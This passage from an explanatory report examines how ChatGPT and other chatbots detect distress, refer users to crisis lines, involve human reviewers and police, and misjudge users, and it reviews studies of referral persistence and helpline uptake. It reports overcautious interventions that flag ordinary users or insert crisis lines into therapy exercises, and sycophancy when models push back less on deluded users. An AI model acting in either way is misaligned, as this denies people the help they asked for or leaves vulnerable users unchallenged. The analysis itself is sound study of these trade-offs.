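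The posts show what users complain about, but not how common misfires are. Wu searched for a protest hashtag, and people ChatGPT treated sensibly had no reason to use it. The number of accounts is tiny next to ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI. But most people annoyed by a chatbot never post about it. The Reddit threads about Claude and GPT-5.2 have the same limits.

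### Scanning, human review and the police

Distress detection software can't find suicidal messages without also checking harmless ones. For heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, reporters asked OpenAI whether it scans every chat, including those of paying users who have opted out of having their chats used for training. OpenAI had not answered when the article appeared, but it is hard to see how the answer could be no.

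Human review and police referrals raise different questions depending on whether a user might hurt themselves or someone else. When OpenAI's software finds users who seem to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban their accounts. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, but its newer policy is firmer. *Our commitment to community safety* says that staff investigate a limited number of serious cases in depth, and that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

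Futurism asked how OpenAI would know where to send police, and why human moderators should have to judge a user's tone. It also warned of swatting, in which someone could impersonate another person and type violent threats so that police raid the victim's home. Swatting seems the most serious of these problems, because a reviewer who sees only the text may not recognize a convincing fake.

In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to involve the police in self-harm cases, but it announced an exception for minors the next month. Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. The newer rule on notifying the police concerns harm to others, so it does not change the policy for suicidal adults. However, human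 reviewers read some adults' self-harm cases, for example before a Trusted Contact notice goes out.

The police can also ask OpenAI for user data. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose such data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". That person could presumably be the user, so police who asked might obtain a suicidal person's chats even if OpenAI never alerted them.

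These objections are about safety as well as privacy. If people with suicidal thoughts believe that a reviewer or a police officer may read their words, some will probably stop typing them. Laura Reiley's proposal to alert the authorities would increase that risk, and her daughter had told the chatbot to keep everything private.

### Adults mistaken for minors

OpenAI also began to roll out age prediction on 20 January 2026 to give extra safeguards to accounts likely to belong to under-18s (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave and can change over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that an account may move into the teen version even if its owner has used the adult one before.

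OpenAI admits that age prediction "is not perfect", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode. To leave it, they have to verify their age with Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says it never sees the ID, Persona returns only a yes or no, and the data is deleted afterwards. Once users have verified their age, OpenAI stops estimating it. When OpenAI announced the plan, it called age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

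An adult whom ChatGPT mistakenly puts in teen mode can correct the mistake by giving up some privacy and confirming their age through Persona, but no document can prove that a user isn't suicidal.

### Whether the complainants are attached or unwell

Defenders of the interventions can reply that some of the people who complain about them need them most. Many #keep4o users were openly attached to GPT-4o. By Wu's count, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping it cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Some people in a manic or psychotic episode also don't realize that they are ill, so a user who sincerely denies being ill may still be ill.

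Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested users' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations repeatedly through three OpenAI models and had an automated grader score 2,100 replies. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini scored about the same on empathy (8.73 and 8.83 out of 10), but GPT-5-mini scored higher on crisis detection (9.20, compared with 8.41 for GPT-4o). The researchers concluded that users had mistaken greater alertness for a loss of empathy.

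But greater alertness is close to what many users were complaining about. None of the study's six scores was designed to measure needless alarm, and Keeman and Keeman say the newer model "sometimes says too much". They also tested the models outside ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the result whether routing misjudged people.

The reply has a worse problem as a general answer to the complaints, because it can turn any objection into a symptom. Protest can be taken as a sign of attachment, and calm insistence on being well as a lack of insight. The claim needs evidence other than the complaint itself, such as what the person wrote before the intervention or the opinion of someone who knows them. Some of the complaints are about triggers that had nothing to do with the user's state of mind, such as the length of a chat. Asking about dating in San Francisco doesn't suggest a crisis either.

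Attachment also explains the objections to routing less well than one might expect. Among posts that opposed routing and similar changes, only 12% gave trust or a relationship as a reason, while 39% argued that the alternatives were not as good. Some users may not have stated their attachment, and the 30% of posts that cited the model's style or the quality of its replies may partly reflect it. But even a user who objects out of attachment can be right that a particular message was harmless.

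### What a quieter chatbot would cost

The better reply is that staying silent can also do harm. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scenarios, in which a minor discloses self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for crisis detection early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Someone who chose the older model for its manner would have had a model that was worse at detecting the danger to the child in this scenario.

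Anthropic faced a similar trade-off. It had trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which it conceded "can sometimes feel excessive to the user", and it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic then had both models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude might have been too agreeable. Haiku changed course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus only 10%. Anthropic thinks the reduction in pushback probably explains the gap. So training a model to push back less can spare ordinary users some unwelcome criticism, but it can also leave a deluded user with less of the disagreement they need.

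No one in danger would be less safe if ChatGPT stopped telling people who ask about dating that they aren't broken. Weakening its instruction to look for signs of psychosis would be riskier, because some of the users ChatGPT misjudges write much like those the instruction is meant to protect.

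## What the evidence shows about accuracy, help-seeking and harm

Distress detection has to find the few people in danger among the very many who write about similar things. How often it flags the wrong people depends on how good the software is and how rare the danger is, and people underestimate the effect of rarity in most of the public debate.

### How many flags are mistakes

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. OpenAI warned that because these conditions are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change these estimates considerably.

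A low base rate (how common a condition is among all the people a system screens) makes false positives very hard to avoid. In the following example, all the numbers are invented except the 0.15%. Among 1,000,000 users, 0.15%, or 1,500 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector flags 90% of them (1,350 people) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 (9,985 people). Only about 12% of the 11,335 people it flags show those signs. That percentage is the detector's precision. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is 90%.

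If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision would rise to about 57%. But a service with 900 million weekly users would still wrongly flag about 900,000 people a week. This scenario is also optimistic because it assumes recall stays at 90%, and making a detector flag fewer people usually makes it miss more real cases. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off in a footnote to its estimates but did not give its own system's precision or recall.

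Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, reported figures for the crisis detector on Koko, an anonymous app on which users support one another. The detector caught 64% of the crisis posts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others, and 90% of the posts it flagged were real crises. That last figure depends on how common crises were in the test sample, and the results imply that they made up roughly a fifth of the posts. If a detector with the same error rates screened a population in which only 0.15% were in crisis, about one flag in 20 would be right.

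Koko also asked the people it flagged whether it had misread them. Of 1,580 people, about two-thirds acknowledged a crisis, 18% said they were not in crisis, and 17% said they were writing about someone else. Yet among those who denied a crisis and later answered a follow-up survey, 41% said they had used a crisis service, about the same rate as other respondents. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of the denials were inaccurate. The follow-up answers may also have been unreliable, since a person who is not in crisis has little reason to contact a crisis line. Either way, a user's denial is weak evidence that the system made a mistake, though it is better evidence than the tone of a complaint.

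Whether a precision of 12% is acceptable depends on the intervention. A company could reasonably show a hotline panel to seven people who don't need it in order to reach one who does. At the same precision, alerts to parents would needlessly frighten seven families for every one whose child was in danger. Human review should remove many of the mistakes before OpenAI sends a Trusted Contact notice, but it is unclear how often its reviewers reject a flag.

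### What chatbots do when a user refuses help

Many people who receive a crisis referral will turn it down. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The opening statements ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The simulated user then declined every referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

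In the Nepal test, every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply and nearly always to a named service. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes other new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Part of the difference may be due to the blunt opening statements in the Nepal test.

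The chatbots differed in how long they kept making referrals after the first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped making referrals after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The table shows five of them, with shares of replies in the middle column and shares of conversations in the others.

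| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety during the refusals | Referred again after the change of subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 83% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help, but its replies hardly ever included a question about whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 included that question in every reply and almost never repeated the referral until the user tried to talk about castles. It then repeated the referral in three-quarters of conversations.

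It is hard to say which of these is better. Repeating a phone number ten times to someone who has refused it seems unlikely to work. But the chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a person who can help. Suicide prevention courses for laypeople teach them to find out what is stopping someone from getting help. Only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal included a question about this. Ursula Whiteside noticed a similar gap in Sophie Rottenberg's chats.

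The chatbots returned to the referral more often when the user's first message was more severe. They did so in 68% of the conversations that opened with an intention to act, compared with 40% of those that opened with a passive wish to be dead. But how long they persisted depended much more on the chatbot than on what the user had disclosed.

The researchers also compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer one stopped sooner. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. The changes at Anthropic and Google were small, since Claude had started near zero and Gemini stayed near ten. Nepal and colleagues could not explain the decline. OpenAI's efforts since GPT-5.3 Instant to make ChatGPT less overbearing may have contributed, but the study didn't test this.

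The only user was simulated, and it never explained a refusal or had second thoughts, as a person might. The researchers used the models through a developer interface, without the hidden instructions and other safeguards of the consumer apps, so someone using ChatGPT might still see a hotline panel after the replies had stopped mentioning a hotline. Because every conversation began with suicidal thoughts, we can't tell from the results how often chatbots press referrals on people who are well.

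### How many people follow a crisis-line prompt

Most of the evidence on whether people act on a referral comes from search engines and support apps. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reported on an advertisement for the US crisis line that appeared when people searched for terms related to suicide. Google displayed it 16,505 times over 16 days in 2019. It led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, or one call for every 163 displays.

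That rate is low, but it is calculated per display, and one person may have seen the advertisement several times. Google's own hotline banner probably appeared above it on many pages, so some people who wanted the number already had it. But there was no comparison group, and some of the 101 callers might have called anyway.

The researchers ran a second campaign in Australia in 2022, with a website offering personal stories and calming activities as well as hotlines. They randomized which version of the website people saw, but not whether they saw the advertisement, so this campaign can't show that the advertisement caused anyone to seek help either. People whose searches openly expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on the advertisement 3.5% of the times it was shown, compared with 5.1% for indirect searches about subjects such as loneliness or debt. If chatbot users respond similarly, the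 people whose risk is easiest to detect may be among the least likely to follow a prompt.

Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied the helpline notices that search engines display. They compared searches on Google and Bing in four places, including two where Bing did not yet show the notices. They found no sign that the notices led people to search for more harmful material, and no detectable increase in searches for help. However, search data do not show whether someone called the number in a notice, so the study could easily have missed the main benefit.

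Koko's randomized trial is more encouraging. Everyone the detector flagged received a list of crisis services. The app asked a random half of them how likely they were to use it, and 22% answered "very likely". It invited those who gave any other answer to choose what was holding them back, then gave them a short response to that concern. Of these users, 53% just wanted to chat and 43% didn't want the police called. In a survey some hours later, 48.9% of this half said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who had received only the list.

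Only 41% of participants answered that survey, and they reported their own behaviour. If no non-respondents had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Morris, one of the researchers, also co-founded Koko. Still, this is the best evidence that an automated referral works better when it includes questions about obstacles, which the chatbots in the Nepal test almost never included.

A Dutch trial did not reproduce the effect. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to get in touch. The researchers asked all of them what was holding them back. Half then read a message tailored to their answer, and the other half read the site's standard advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the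 standard group followed a direct link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored group did say they were more likely to make contact later.

About a third of both groups followed the link, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the site's ordinary self-test go on to its contact page. The comparison is loose because the participants had volunteered for a study. But both groups had to think about their reluctance and then choose between a helpline button and an exit button, which may have mattered more than the wording they saw in between.

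Uptake of crisis services can also stay low with a purpose-built tool. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024) reports that participants found a smartphone version of Koko's approach easy to use, but few of them used the services.

There is less direct evidence about chatbots. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked people what they did after turning to conversational AI in a crisis. One respondent was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Overall, 16% of respondents went to sleep, which the researchers consider less desirable than seeking help but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Others went on to seek professional or peer support. Counting hotline calls would miss all of these outcomes.

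### What misplaced interventions do to people

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Participants read about cases in which a chatbot had refused to engage with someone, and rated the psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 4.07 among the professionals and 3.64 among the users.

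Both averages are close to the neutral midpoint of 4, and opinions varied much more within each group than between them. The sample was small, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves. The researchers took the cases from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. They also defined a refusal as any failure to engage in the way a user expected, which covers far more than crisis interventions and included a chatbot that wouldn't write an angry letter. The ratings therefore don't settle whether crisis interventions hurt people, and they give little support to the idea that clinicians and users hold opposite views.

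The researchers' interviews with six users and ten professionals are more useful because they show how a misreading can do damage. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A woman avoided the 988 line because she feared a call could bring the police to her door, a worry many of Koko's users shared. Another man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which he thought made the advice easier to take.

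The professionals generally favoured referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's own attempts at crisis support were too unpredictable. But one said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking which of two services the person would prefer, to give them at least some choice.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 simulated moments from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients describe a traumatic memory and stay with the distress it causes. The models often interrupted the exercise to calm the patient. Three other AI models graded the replies and flagged 274 cases in which a model had inserted crisis lines or emergency services where they didn't belong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for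 139 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only two, so safety training does not seem to make such insertions unavoidable.

Exposure therapy is a poor guide to ordinary chat, however. The distress it causes is part of the treatment, and a therapist has assessed the patient beforehand and is there to manage it. When someone describes a trauma to ChatGPT, no therapist has assessed them or is there to help, so a few calming words or a crisis number may be the right response.

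One error was that Gemini sometimes treated a memory as a present emergency. It told a simulated patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. This would be a mistake in any setting, and people also talk about old traumas in ordinary chats and write fiction about them.

In another test, Suhas and colleagues used exercises in which a patient learns to challenge an unhelpful thought. When they added distress, such as a mention of self-harm, to harmless exercises, Sonnet's safety insertions rose from under 1% of cases to 31%. They count this as interference with the therapy. For a general chatbot, checking on someone who has just mentioned hurting themselves does not seem like a fault.

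No clinician graded any of these replies. The AI graders disagreed about the level of risk in 71% of cases, and therefore about whether a crisis response was warranted. This is also a problem for detection, because a company can't measure its false positives until it has decided which cases are real crises.

### The outcomes nobody has measured

No study appears to have compared people who received an automatic crisis intervention from a general chatbot with similar people who did not, and then checked whether they found help or came to harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), a review published in August, found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or use of treatment. It also found that nobody had examined whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. Nor has anyone followed people after a needless intervention to see whether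 they stopped confiding in the chatbot or became less willing to seek help elsewhere.

Two works come closer, but neither fills the gap. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) cites a finding that 3% of users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. This finding is self-reported and has no comparison group. The review attributes such benefits mainly to relief from loneliness and help with managing emotions. If that is right, an intervention that cuts a conversation short could remove some of that benefit. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) is a prospective study of a deployed mental health chatbot with human reviewers, so its results may not apply to a hotline panel in ChatGPT.

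It would be unethical to withhold crisis information from people at risk just to see what happened. Koko and the Dutch helpline avoided this by giving everyone a referral or advice and varying what came with it. OpenAI could do the same. Koko needed about six weeks of new sign-ups to find its 1,580 participants. By OpenAI's estimate, that many ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in well under an hour. The company could also ask the people it flags whether it has misread them. Some would deny a real crisis, as some of Koko's users may have done, but their answers would still provide a first public estimate of how often ChatGPT flags people by mistake.
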